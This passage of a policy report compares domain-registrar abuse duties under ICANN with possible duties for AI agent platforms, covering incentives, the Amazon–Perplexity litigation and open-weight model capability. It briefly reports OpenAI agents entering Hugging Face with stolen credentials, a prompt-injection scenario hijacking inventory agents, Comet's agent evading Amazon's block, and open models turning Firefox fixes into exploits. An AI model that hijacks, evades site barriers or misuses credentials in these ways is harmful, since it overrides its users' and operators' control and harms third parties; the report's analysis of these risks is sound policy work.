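Spammers could replace a web address far more easily than they could replace a bank, yet domain registrars now have a duty to act against phishing and malware. Registrars also resemble tool registries more closely than banks do, because they maintain a listing that computers use to find something that somebody else runs.

### From ICANN to the holder of a name

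A domain name such as example.com stands in for the numerical address of a computer. When someone types the name, their device looks up the number. Four parties are involved in each name:

1. ICANN, the nonprofit organisation that coordinates the system worldwide, contracts with one registry for each generic ending, such as .com or .org.
2. The registry maintains the authoritative database of names under its ending. Verisign does this for .com.
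3. Registrars sell names to the public, directly or through resellers. Each registrar needs ICANN's accreditation and a contract with the registry.
4. The holder registers a name and accepts the registrar's terms.

ICANN has no contract with phishers, but it can require registrars by contract to act against them, and it can end the accreditation of registrars that don't. This is a serious threat because a .com name works only if it is in Verisign's database, and registrars need accreditation to put names there. A registrar that leaves abuse reports to a reseller is still answerable to ICANN for them.

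Roughly 250 other domain endings belong to countries and territories, such as .cn for China and .ru for Russia. Their registries set their own rules and aren't bound by ICANN's requirements on abuse.

### What the 2024 amendments require

Before 5 April 2024, registrars had to publish a contact for abuse reports and investigate those reports. Amendments that took effect on that date added a duty to stop or disrupt the abuse. GAC's *DNS Abuse Mitigation*, a June 2026 briefing for the governments that advise ICANN, records that registrars approved the amendments by 94 per cent and registries by 80 per cent. ICANN's *2024 Global Amendments to the 2013 Registrar Accreditation Agreement* explains that, before the vote, both groups proposed leaving out access to registration data and abuses in website content, and ICANN agreed.

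ICANN's *Advisory* lists the five kinds of domain name system (DNS) abuse that the duty covers: malware, botnets (networks of infected computers under an attacker's control), phishing, pharming (secretly redirecting people to a fake site), and spam that delivers any of the other four. The list does not include selling counterfeit pills.

A registrar must act promptly once it has "actionable evidence", meaning enough readily available information to reasonably conclude that someone is using the name for DNS abuse. It must weigh the harm against the damage its response would do to innocent users. A registry with such evidence must at least refer the name to the registrar or act itself. There is no fixed deadline, but ICANN gives examples:

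- A registrar learns that a five-day-old name leads only to a copy of a bank's login page. It suspends the name within two business days.
- A phishing page appears on one franchisee's part of a car dealership's three-year-old site. Suspension would cut off the whole company's websites and email, so the registrar instead tells the company to remove the page by a set date.
- Police warn a registry about a botnet that will use names nobody has registered yet. The registry creates those names itself and redirects them, which no single registrar could do as well.

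Suspending a domain name removes it from the file that other computers consult to find the site. The site's server keeps running, but people can no longer reach it by that name. A registrar that breaches its duties and doesn't correct the breach can lose its accreditation.

### What spammers did when registrars intervened

In *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention* (2011), Liu, Levchenko and colleagues measured the effects of two earlier attempts to deny spammers domain names. Until December 2009, spammers favored China's .cn names because they sold for as little as one yuan (about 15 US cents) and required few documents. The Chinese registry then began demanding paper documents, and the lowest price rose to about $10. Spammers stopped registering .cn names almost immediately. They used up their existing stock over the next six weeks and then switched to .ru, where registrations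 rose to the earlier .cn level. The total volume of spam didn't change, so *r* in the reduction formula was close to 1.

The other attempt was more selective. In September 2010 eNom, a registrar with about 8 per cent of the market, agreed to act on information from LegitScript, a company that vets online pharmacies. Liu and colleagues had a list of 14,286 .com names that led to pharmacies advertised in spam, and eNom was the registrar for 1,223 of them. They checked what had happened to those names by late January 2011.

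| Outcome | Names | Share |
|---|---|---|
| eNom suspended the name | 825 | 67% |
| Still active | 190 | 16% |
| Moved to another registrar | 151 | 12% |
| No longer in the .com file | 57 | 5% |

The 12 per cent understates displacement because it counts names, not businesses. A spammer who lost a name could register a new one elsewhere. Liu and colleagues suspect that spammers transferred only the names they had invested in, for instance by getting them ranked in search engines. One sales programme moved 100 names to the same registrar over three days in October, apparently to escape the next round of suspensions.

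eNom also acted too late to do much damage. Most of the suspensions came on 22 December, more than seven weeks after the researchers had finished collecting the spam. An earlier study of one spam network had found that its advertised names lasted less than six days on average. And because eNom had only 9 per cent of the pharmacy names, it suspended about 6 per cent of the total.

Liu and colleagues concluded that action by one registry or registrar would probably be ineffective, and that ICANN would have to extend such measures worldwide, for example by requiring photo identification. The 2024 amendments partly follow this advice. They bind every registrar that sells generic names, which removes some of the easy alternatives, but they don't require photo identification or raise the price of a name.

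### Enforcement since 2024

ICANN opened 192 investigations in the first six months of enforcing its DNS abuse requirements, according to its *Enforcement of Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse Mitigation Requirements* (2025). It had resolved 154 of them, leading to the suspension of over 2,700 domain names. By April 2026 it had opened nearly 530 investigations, which had contributed to action against more than 25,000 names, according to the registrar NiceNIC's *ICANN Reports Two Years of DNS Abuse Enforcement*. New investigations therefore slowed from 32 a month to about 19, but each covered more names on average.

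Between July 2025 and June 2026 ICANN closed an average of 1,168 abuse complaints a month, and dismissed 1,129 of them (97 per cent) as invalid. This shows how much sorting a duty to act on notice can create, but not that the reported sites were harmless, because a complaint can be invalid if it lacks evidence or concerns something outside the contract. In April 2026 ICANN received 4,420 new abuse complaints, against an average of 1,030 a month over the previous 12 months, according to its *Contractual Compliance Report* (2026).

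Abuse is spread very unevenly across registrars. Domain Incite's *“Bulletproof” registrar gets an ICANN bollocking* notes that in November 2025, ICANN's data contained phishing reports about roughly 48 per cent of the names at one registrar, MainReg. This is encouraging for enforcement because a regulator can concentrate on a few bad registrars, although a criminal needs only one of them.

The case of Trustname.com, an Estonian registrar, shows how slowly a contract can work. ICANN's *Notice of Breach of Registrar Accreditation Agreement* (2026) describes a domain name used to steal payment card details. Trustname had all the evidence it needed on 2 July but didn't confirm the abuse until 11 July. It then reported that it had suspended the name, but the name was still active on 13 July. Trustname said that it had lifted the suspension by accident and had reinstated it, but the name was still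 active the next day.

ICANN sent the registrar Trustname four breach notices in 78 days and terminated its accreditation effective 11 September. CircleID's *ICANN Terminates Two Registrars as DNS Abuse and Compliance Failures Escalate* reports that the share of Trustname's names with phishing reports rose from about 0.7 per cent in January to 10 per cent in August, while the company was supposedly improving. ICANN moves a terminated registrar's names to other registrars, so termination stops a lenient registrar from selling more names but doesn't suspend those it has already sold.

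Even a diligent registrar may act after the harm has occurred. The DNS Research Federation (DNSRF) estimates that most DNS abuse happens within 24 hours of an attacker activating a name. The two business days in ICANN's bank example would be too long for many victims, although suspension would still protect people who had not yet opened the message.

There is little recent evidence on displacement. According to Domain Incite, ICANN accused Trustname of letting abusive customers transfer their domain names to other registrars when it should have suspended them. One registrar's conduct can't show how common this is across the market, but a name transferred this way stays online, so the attacker can keep using it without interruption.

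ICANN's figures can't show whether the amendments have reduced phishing overall. Its board has acknowledged, in a statement quoted by GAC, that its compliance staff see only the abuse in their own cases. The staff don't see when a registrar suspends more names simply because the duty exists, or when an attacker buys a replacement name. Bunton (2026) of the NetBeacon Institute points out that when a name stops working, it can be hard to tell who changed its settings or deleted it, so outside researchers may not know whether the registrar acted or the attacker had finished with it.

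ICANN plans to start reviewing high-risk registrars without waiting for complaints. Under its *Proactive DNS Abuse Mitigation Enforcement Framework* (2026), ICANN would judge these reviews partly by whether reported domain names stay online for less time, which is a better measure than the number of investigations. A working group is also drafting a rule that would require a registrar that confirms abuse of one name to check related names, such as others in the same account. The group's initial report is due by February 2027. A similar rule would have been useful at ClawHub, where a single account published hundreds of malicious skills.

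### Objections to control through naming

A registrar can see a customer's account and public web page, but not the emails that lead people to the page or what the server does with the information they enter. It may therefore rely on blocklists, which security companies compile for their own purposes. Farzaneh (2026), in a message to ICANN's working group, objects that calling a name malicious because it appears on such a list relies on "hearsay". She was responding to a study by the consultancy Interisle, which classed between 10 and 20 per cent of domains as registered for bad purposes. A blocklist entry gives a registrar good reason to inspect a site, but not enough reason to suspend it without looking.

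Another drawback is that a registrar can suspend only a whole domain name, not a single page or subdomain. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents relied partly on public websites and on one Modal customer's application. Suspending the domain name of any of these services would have cut off all its other users.

Attackers can also use country-code endings, which ICANN's abuse duties don't cover. One of these is .ai, which belongs to Anguilla and is used by many AI companies. National law may fill part of the gap. The European Union's network security rules address some aspects of DNS abuse, and CircleID's *Attacking DNS Abuse* argues that they have overtaken ICANN's contracts. But such rules vary by country, and spammers moved from .cn to .ru because of the difference.

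Supporters of the amendments can reply that narrow categories and an evidence requirement keep the harm small. This is fairly convincing for phishing, because anyone can compare a fake login page with the real one, a bank can confirm that the page isn't its own, and hardly any lawful speech looks like a phishing page. The requirement to consider collateral damage also protects the car dealership in ICANN's example. But the protection depends on the categories staying narrow, and there is pressure to widen them. CircleID's *ICANN’s Upcoming Policy on DNS Abuse Mitigation* notes that EU financial rules now include domain takedowns as an enforcement measure, and calls for human rights safeguards. One proposal from the NetBeacon Institute would let domain holders challenge mistaken suspensions, which matters more as the grounds for suspension become harder to verify.

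Narrow categories also leave out real harms. The forged $4,000 invoice may have come from a domain name resembling the supplier's. ICANN's definition of phishing covers tricking people into revealing sensitive information, but the forger wants money, so the registrar might have no duty to act even if the bookkeeping firm reported the name.

### How tool registries compare

| | Domain registrar | Tool registry |
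|---|---|---|
| What it can see | The name, the customer's account and any public page | The description, and the code if it stores it |
| What it can do | Make a name stop working for everyone | Remove a listing; installed tools keep working |
| Identity checks | Verification of contact details, within 15 days | Often only control of an account or a domain |
| Cost of starting again | Typically a few dollars for a new name | Often nothing but a new account |
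| Common rules | ICANN's contract for all generic endings | None |

A tool registry that stores code can inspect a product more thoroughly than a registrar can inspect a website, but its remedy is much weaker. If the registry removes the payment connector's listing, the bookkeeping firm stays connected. But the firm reaches the connector at a web address, so if the registrar suspended the domain name, it would soon cut off every customer using that name. The registrar may therefore have more power over a malicious remote connector than the registry that lists it. It is less clear whether the registrar would have a duty to use that power, because a connector that leaks invoices doesn't clearly fit any of ICANN's five categories of DNS abuse.

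Neither intermediary knows its customers well. Registrars have 15 days to verify a customer's contact details, far longer than a typical phishing site lasts, and governments want ICANN to re-examine the limit. A working email address also doesn't identify its owner. The MCP Registry's domain-based names have the same weakness, because they prove only that a publisher controls a domain.

Tool registries have no common contract, and writing one would not be enough to make it enforceable. ICANN has leverage because nobody can use a .com name without an entry in Verisign's database. But an agent can connect to an MCP server that isn't listed in any catalogue, as long as it has the server's address. A catalogue expelled from a voluntary scheme could keep operating as before, and so could the tools it listed. Expulsion would hurt the catalogue only if the applications that run agents refused tools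 from unapproved catalogues, either by choice or because a law required it.

### Names for agents

Some engineers want to give agents a naming system of their own. Raskar, Chari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DNS*, argue that the existing system changes too slowly for agents that may move between servers every few seconds. They propose the NANDA index, in which looking up an agent takes three steps:

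1. The index returns a small signed record of at most 120 bytes, with links to further information about the agent.
2. One link leads to the agent's "AgentFacts", a signed document that describes what the agent can do and where to reach it. An outside issuer, such as a company or certification body, can vouch for the claims.
3. The other party checks the signatures and contacts the agent directly.

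The credentials would last less than five minutes, and the design aims to let the issuer revoke them in under a second. That would be far faster than Trustname's nine-day investigation, but only if someone had already decided that the agent was harmful. Revocation also works only if the parties dealing with the agent check its credentials. Once two agents have made contact, they don't need the index again until their session expires, so deleting an index entry could leave existing connections running.

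NANDA would not have ICANN's authority over registrars. Raskar and colleagues describe it as a "quilt" of registries and write that it "need not authenticate, authorize and govern all agents". A company could list its agents in the index individually, or list only its own agent store and control which agents it contains. If the company listed only the store, the index operator could only remove the whole store, much as a registrar can only suspend a whole domain name.

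AGNTCY, another agent directory, would be even harder to use for enforcement. It identifies each record by a fingerprint of its contents, so any participating server can hold an identical copy. Singh and colleagues explain that its way of choosing among copies avoids "centralized choke points". The directory therefore keeps working if one server fails, but no single operator can remove a record. By contrast, Microsoft's Entra Agent ID lets a company withdraw access from its own agents, but not from anyone else's.

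A registrar can also run an agent naming service. GoDaddy, one of the largest registrars, has introduced an Agent Name Service that uses digital certificates to link an agent's identity to a domain name. Such an operator might be able to revoke one agent's certificate without taking down the business's whole website and email. It would also have the customer's billing details. But ICANN's contract covers only the domain name, not the agent's certificate, so a duty to act would require a new contract or a law. The *Agent Identity Registry* draft borrows its structure from the domain name system, so such a contract could fit within it.

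All these systems can control only agents that need to be found or recognised. The bookkeeping firm's agent needs no public name, because it logs in to the bank with the firm's own credentials. OpenAI's agents didn't need one to enter Hugging Face either, because they used stolen credentials.

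## What would platforms gain or lose by policing agents?

Agent platforms are not bound by a contract like the one ICANN has with domain registrars, so how carefully they police agents depends largely on how policing affects their income.

### How platforms earn money

Agent platforms charge by subscription, task, model call or hour of running time, and often combine these methods. Marketplaces may take a commission on paid tools. A cloud company or model developer can afford to sell its agent platform cheaply because it also earns money when the agents use its computing power or models.

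| Source of income | What the operator loses by halting an agent | Harms that threaten the income |
|---|---|---|
| Usage fees | The fees for the halted work | Runaway agents that leave customers with large bills |
| Subscriptions | Nothing, unless the customer leaves | Failures that customers notice before they renew |
| Commissions on tools | Sales of any tool it removes | Malicious tools that make buyers distrust the catalogue |
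| Cloud or model sales | The computing or model use | Security failures that put large contracts at risk |

Customers leave over harms that they notice and can trace to the platform, such as stolen passwords or deleted files. But the platform loses only their fees, which may be far smaller than the harm. Suppose a platform charges each business customer $300 a year. A new payment check would cost the platform $50,000 a year and prevent 20 thefts of $4,000 each, so it would save customers $80,000, more than it costs. Yet if only the 20 robbed customers left, the platform would lose just $6,000 a year in fees. The check would pay for itself in retained fees only if each theft would otherwise drive away more than eight customers.

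The platform could instead charge for the check. The check costs $5 per customer and saves the average customer $8, so a $6 price rise would leave both sides better off. This works only if customers can tell a platform whose check catches forgeries from one that only advertises a check. If the thefts harmed strangers instead, customers would have little reason to pay the extra $6.

### Will companies build safeguards anyway?

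Chan argues in *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?* that companies have strong incentives to build most of what agents need, because it makes their products more useful. People prefer agents they can control, so companies will build spending limits, previews of risky actions and undo functions. They will also build ways for agents to identify themselves to websites and deal with other agents. Companies have weaker incentives to manage what Chan calls systemic risks, because few buyers choose an agent by its effect on society.

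Theft from a customer is the easier test for this argument. ClawHub's record partly supports it, since the marketplace introduced automatic scanning within weeks of Koi's report on malicious skills. Chan similarly expects security to improve because demand for it rises after a prominent failure. But the first victims have already lost their money by then, and four of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index still had no documented way to stop an agent mid-task. Chan also accepts that a company's interests can differ from its users'. For example, a platform that earns usage fees might set the default spending limit too high. He compares this with credit cards, where regulation made it easier for customers to dispute fraudulent charges.

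Platforms have much less commercial reason to stop agents that harm strangers. A customer whose agents send thousands of fraudulent emails a day may be satisfied, pay on time and use the platform heavily, so closing the account would cost the platform more than closing a typical one. The platform's main commercial reason to act is to protect its reputation, which suffers only if someone connects the fraud with the platform. OpenAI tightened its rules on pausing tests after investigators had traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents. A platform whose customer takes $50 from each of 500 strangers may never face that publicity.

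Chan's example of a systemic risk affects both customers and outsiders. Several businesses use the same company's agent to manage their inventory, and an attacker hides instructions on a supplier's website that hijack the agent at every one of these businesses. Companies could pool anonymised records of agent behaviour to look for such attacks, and could agree on "circuit breakers" that restrict agents in an emergency. Chan expects competition to discourage some of this cooperation. The United States created its Financial Stability Oversight Council only after the 2008 financial crisis, and its securities regulator standardised circuit breakers on stock exchanges after the 1987 crash.

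Even so, Chan advises governments to monitor the situation and not intervene significantly yet. Governments may lack the technical skill to build this infrastructure, and users may distrust what they build. This advice is persuasive for harms to customers, who can complain and switch, but less so for harms to strangers, because both of his precedents followed a disaster. He also notes that academic and independent researchers may be unable to obtain monitoring data. A government that wanted to wait for evidence might therefore need to at least require incident reporting straight away.

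### When a model developer or cloud company owns the platform

An agent platform owned by a model developer or a cloud company could probably police agents better than an independent platform could. A model developer can combine the traffic it sees across many accounts with the platform's customer records and settings. If its agents keep paying forged invoices, it can both retrain the model and tighten the platform's approval rules. A cloud company may know what else the customer runs on its servers.

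A platform owned by a model developer also has a conflict of interest. An independent platform that finds one model unusually easy to deceive can recommend another developer's, but a developer-owned platform would lose sales by recommending a competitor's model over its own. It also has a reason to blame an outside tool for an accident that its own model might have caused.

The same conflict affects access. Chan suggests that a company could let preferred agents make more requests per minute, or secretly exempt them from defences against bots. Suppose a platform sells its own payment connector and makes an outside company's connector wait three weeks for a security review. The delay may be justified, because the platform can read its own connector's code but not code on someone else's server. The platform may also be using the delay to sell more of its own connectors. A rival or regulator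 would struggle to tell the platform's motive from the delay alone.

### The market-power objection

A legal duty to police agents would give platforms a respectable reason to exclude rivals. Card networks and their banks dropped lawful merchants even though most of those merchants didn't compete with them.

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, expect most agents to be controlled by the companies that dominate search, shopping and communication, or by the AI companies trying to replace them. They use "platform" for intermediaries, including both online services that agents visit and companies that sell agent platforms. Such a company could make its agent favour the company's own products or those of advertisers. The agent would also gather so much information about the user over the years that switching would mean starting again with an agent that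 had none. The company could also use safety guardrails to enforce its own rules on users, whether or not those rules were legitimate.

Their alternative is the "agent advocate", an agent that acts only for its user and runs on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. To make such agents possible, they call for public access to computing power and independent models, open technical standards, and competition rules that stop large services from blocking agents. Agents would also carry identifying credentials.

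The evidence for this forecast comes mostly from older markets. Kapoor and colleagues cite research on platforms that favour themselves, and give the example of eBay, which looks for and prohibits users' attempts to exchange contact details. These cases show what large intermediaries have done when they could, but not how agent platforms treat outside agents. Chan, writing specifically about agents, found it unclear whether favouritism would arise.

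*Superplatforms Are Strategically Compelled to Counteract AI Agents* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains why large services might resist outside agents even without a safety duty. Google and Amazon earn money by choosing what users see and selling prominent positions. Google's advertising revenue was $264 billion in 2024. An agent that goes directly to the product its user wants skips the advertisements, and the agent's maker can then sell recommendations instead.

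A service that builds its own agent solves only part of its problem. Amazon's shopping agent can't book a taxi and a hotel, so users may still prefer a general agent. A service can also charge for access through an application programming interface (API), a connection designed for software, but this works only against agents that use the API. Other agents click and scroll through the ordinary website as a person would, and are much harder to detect. Lin and colleagues think a service could therefore decide to interfere with those agents directly, though they don't recommend it.

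The title's "compelled" is too strong. Lin and colleagues themselves describe disruption as "a possible outcome, not an inevitable one", since a service and an agent company can share revenue. For example, an agent might find a product and hand the sale to the shop's own checkout. Their evidence that agents are already taking traffic is also weak. They cite the fall in Google's share of global search below 90 per cent for the first time since 2015, but that is a small change and could have other causes.

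Defenders of large companies' agents have some good replies. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that these companies have more data, engineers and security staff, so many people may prefer their agents. Independent agent companies also need to make money and could later act against their users' interests. Lin and colleagues accept this risk, and would judge agent companies by whether they disclose commissions, let users inspect how the agent ranks its choices, and make it easy to leave.

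### Amazon and Perplexity

The best-documented dispute over outside agents involves Amazon and Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity with a built-in agent that can shop for its user. Amazon is the online service here, and Comet's agent doesn't run on its platform, but the dispute shows how security and commercial motives can support the same decision.

According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleged that it had told Perplexity that agents must act openly in its store and that Comet's agent was not allowed there. Amazon said it set up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it. Amazon sued in November. According to Mondaq, Amazon alleged that Perplexity had disguised Comet as a human user, and Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a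 competing product that undermined its advertising and upselling. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over 'Agentic' Shopping Tool* (2025) notes that Amazon was developing similar tools, including Buy For Me, which lets people shop across brands within Amazon's app.

The preliminary injunction against Perplexity, dated 9 March 2026, relied on federal and Californian laws against hacking. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that had suspended it, vacated it on 4 August. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the decision depended on how the agent works:

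1. The user asks the agent to buy something.
2. The agent takes screenshots of the browser on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back instructions on what to do next.
4. The user's computer carries them out and communicates with Amazon.

The court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to win under either law. It also found Amazon's cybersecurity concerns unconvincing and its evidence of other harm weak. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes the court's view that an injunction would "needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but on 10 September the Ninth Circuit left the decision in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

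That ruling is the latest, but the case continues in the district court. The appeals court ruled only on whether Amazon should get an injunction before trial, and it left open claims based on contract or other civil wrongs. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, which relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

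Amazon blocked Meta's agent, Muse, and showed shoppers a notice that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating the conditions of use they had accepted. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, attributes the block to concerns about security, privacy and transparency. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta said at launch that Muse can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them. Amazon also objects that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages.

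Lin and colleagues suggest that a restriction is easier to justify if it is narrow and addresses a demonstrable risk, such as stolen credentials or spam. It looks more like exclusion if it is broad or hidden and spares the company's own agents. Amazon's objections about identification and passwords are narrow, and its block was at least visible to shoppers. Its objection about personalisation is much closer to protecting its sales methods. Amazon could address its security concerns without banning Muse by requiring agents to identify themselves and never store passwords. If it still refused an agent that met those conditions, its security explanation would be much less believable.

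The ruling also affects how companies design agents. Cooley advises that an agent that contacts websites from its maker's own servers is legally riskier than one that works through the user's computer. A hosted platform may be more exposed than Perplexity was, and could reduce its risk by routing traffic through the customer's machine. Perplexity still received the screenshots and directed each step, so this design changes who is legally responsible more than what the company can see. A safety duty based on who "accesses" a website would create the same loophole, so it would work better to base the duty on what the company can see and stop.

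### Is it too early to require access?

Kapoor and colleagues would forbid large services from blocking agents that use their websites, and might require them to offer an API to authorised agents. The AI AGENT Act would impose a similar access rule. One objection is that such rules are premature while agents remain insecure. A shop would have to admit agents that a hidden instruction on a product page could hijack, and would probably have to deal with the resulting refunds and angry customers. Kapoor and colleagues concede that ensuring an agent's loyalty to its user "is far from solved", and that a decentralised economy of agents would be riskier than one run by large platforms. Unconditional access would also discourage investment in safety, as it does in Zhang and Xu's model.

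But waiting until security problems are solved could mean waiting indefinitely, since people still deceive human employees with forged invoices. Meanwhile, large services can develop their own agents and attract users who later find it hard to leave. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) includes comments by the law professor Eric Goldman, who writes that companies need the right to keep hostile traffic off their servers but will claim more of that right than they need. He also worries that people could face serious legal liability if they had to check each website's permission before using an agent there.

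The objection is therefore strong against a rule that admits every agent, but much weaker against one that admits only agents meeting published security conditions. A service could first let agents search and compare prices, where a hijacked agent does less damage, and let them make purchases once they had a good record.

### Which remedies would help?

Lawmakers could try to correct platforms' incentives in at least five ways, and each creates a problem of its own.

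A safe harbour would protect a platform from liability if it had taken reasonable care, for instance by keeping logs, requiring approval for payments to new accounts and responding quickly to warnings. The platform could then search its logs without fearing that what it found would make it liable, and would be less tempted to drop every risky customer. However, a platform may take only the listed precautions, even after attackers have learned to evade them. Large companies may also persuade regulators to define reasonable care in terms of products those companies already sell. Revising the list regularly would help, as would removing protection from a platform that ignores a specific warning.

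Platforms bear little of the loss when they wrongly block someone, and a duty to give written reasons and hear appeals would make them bear more of it. Specific reasons would also make disguised exclusion easier to detect. Amazon's notice to Muse users cited a breach of its conditions of use but didn't mention passwords or identification. But a detailed explanation also shows a fraudster what to change. A platform could tell the customer which action it had blocked and what evidence would restore access, and disclose its detection method only to an independent reviewer. Appeals would also take staff time. If 5 per cent of the 10,098 agents flagged in the earlier example led to appeals, and each took two hours, the platform would need about 1,000 hours. A business waiting to pay its employees would need an answer the same day.

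Non-discrimination rules are meant to keep a platform from favouring its own agents and tools. The platform would have to apply the same security tests and waiting times to the outside payment connector as to its own. Such rules are hard to enforce because a platform can set the same requirements for everyone and still favour itself. A requirement that every connector run on the platform's own cloud, for example, would be no burden to the platform. Chan suggests that consumer protection agencies could test new agents and infrastructure for neutrality. The agencies might submit similar connectors under different publishers' names and compare the results. Platforms that feared discrimination claims might also admit tools they had good reason to refuse, so the rules need an exception for security risks that the platform can document.

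Independent certification means that a platform no longer decides alone whether a competitor is safe. It also helps customers see whether a platform's payment check works, which makes them more willing to pay for one. But certifiers usually depend on fees from the companies they assess and may not want to fail them. Agents and tools also change often, so a certificate can soon be out of date. A regulator could choose the certifier for each company and require a new assessment after major changes, though both would add to the cost.

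That cost matters most to small companies. A $50,000 annual assessment would cost the platform with 10,000 customers $5 per customer, but it would cost one with 100 customers $500 per customer, more than the $300 a year each customer pays. Lawyers, appeals staff and security reviews also cost small platforms more per customer to some degree, so duties meant to restrain large platforms can leave them with fewer competitors.

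Duties that grow with a platform's size would reduce this advantage. But a fraudster can choose a platform just below the threshold, and a growing company may try to stay below it. Size is also a poor measure of danger, because a platform with 100 customers may run agents that can empty their bank accounts. A better rule would consider both the number of customers and what the agents can do. Any platform whose agents move money or run commands on other people's computers could have a few basic duties, such as providing a contact for warnings, keeping a log and being able to stop one agent without stopping the rest. Outside audits and a staffed appeals process could wait until the platform had enough customers to pay for them.

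## Can builders avoid the platforms by running open-source software themselves?

Any duty that makes an agent platform more expensive or more intrusive gives some customers a reason to move to another platform or host the agent themselves. Self-hosting is legal, and much of the software for it is free. Self-hosting removes the platform operator from the agent loop, but the agent usually still depends on several other companies.

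### The parts of a self-hosted stack

OpenClaw, the agent software served by the ClawHub marketplace, is the best-known example. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, published it in November 2025 as a weekend project called Clawdbot. According to O'Reilly, users sent it text messages, and it managed their calendars, sorted their email, ran scripts and browsed the web. Steinberger joined OpenAI in February 2026, and the project moved to an open-source foundation.

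GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* reports that OpenClaw had about 388,000 stars and 81,000 forks by 26 August 2026. Neither figure is a count of users, and many developers fork a project only to suggest a change to it. Franzen (2026) reports in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding* that public interest had cooled considerably since its peak in March.

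OpenClaw's maintainers can't stop a copy running on someone else's computer, but the framework is only one of five things an agent needs.

| Part | Common choice | Most independent choice | Who can still cut off the independent choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Rented from a laboratory | An open-weight model, downloaded | Nobody |
| Framework | OpenClaw, with regular updates | A saved copy that the user maintains | Nobody |
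| Machine | A laptop or rented server | The user's own hardware | Nobody |
| Tools | Skills from ClawHub; remote MCP servers | Tools the user writes | Nobody, unless a tool calls an outside service |
| Accounts | Email, bank, code-sharing site | The same accounts | The online service |

Many OpenClaw users ran the framework themselves but took skills from one central registry, where researchers found hundreds of malicious ones, and sent their prompts to an AI laboratory's model. Self-hosting in this way means no outside platform runs the agent, but users still depend on the registry and the laboratory.

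Suppose the bookkeeping firm moves its payment agent to OpenClaw on an office computer. If it keeps renting the same model, the laboratory still receives the text of every invoice, and the payment connector and the bank work as before. If it also switches to an open-weight model on its own hardware, the laboratory is no longer involved, but the agent still needs the bank to make payments.

### When Anthropic restricted OpenClaw

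A model developer can raise the cost of using software that it neither wrote nor runs, as Anthropic did with OpenClaw in April 2026. Anthropic's Claude was the preferred model among OpenClaw users, and many paid for it through a flat monthly subscription. From 4 April, Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their plans' allowances through outside frameworks, as The Next Web (2026) reported. Subscribers had to pay separately for that use, and some faced costs up to 50 times higher. Steinberger called the decision a betrayal of open-source developers.

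Anthropic partly reversed the change in May, letting outside tools back onto paid plans but giving subscribers a separate monthly credit for them, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). The dispute was about money, because flat-rate subscriptions were expensive for Anthropic to honour when subscribers used coding agents. A person might send a model dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, while a coding agent can send thousands of requests.

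A developer could use the same power for safety, for instance by serving only frameworks that ask a person for approval before making a payment. This would be hard to enforce, because users can edit open-source software and make it identify itself as an approved version. The developer would see the text of the agent's requests, but would have to rely on the framework's report that a person had approved the payment.

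Users can also switch to another laboratory's model. Many of the people who complained on social media about the new terms said they were switching to Codex, and OpenAI offered new business customers two months of free use. These replies don't show how many people left, but they suggest that someone who loses access to one laboratory's model will often try another laboratory's before going to the trouble of running an open-weight one. A safety condition on model access would therefore need the support of several laboratories, or a law that bound them all.

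### How capable is an open-weight model?

A few years ago, builders who gave up closed models had to accept a much weaker agent. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the current gap with an index that scores old and new models on a common scale. For each open-weight model, he found the date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score.

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. A closed model had first reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier, so Kimi was about three months behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

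These figures depend on the date. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. It has grown by a day each day since, and will keep growing until someone releases a better open-weight model. Averages are steadier, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag between January and May 2026 at four months. The laboratories may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released.

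The gap in hacking ability is somewhat wider. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scores where the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two slightly older models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It found that they performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025.

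A model that is half a year behind can still do harm. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. This worked for six releases and cost roughly $1,000 for each.

These measurements compare the best open-weight models with the best closed ones, but many self-hosters can't run the best open-weight models at home. The largest have around a trillion parameters, which take up 500 gigabytes of memory even when compressed to half a byte each. A good laptop has 32 or 64. Most people would have to rent a server or pay a company that runs the model for many customers. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models from up to a year earlier. That estimate is old for this field, but users who rent powerful machines are probably still a few months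 behind the best models, with those using only their own hardware further behind.

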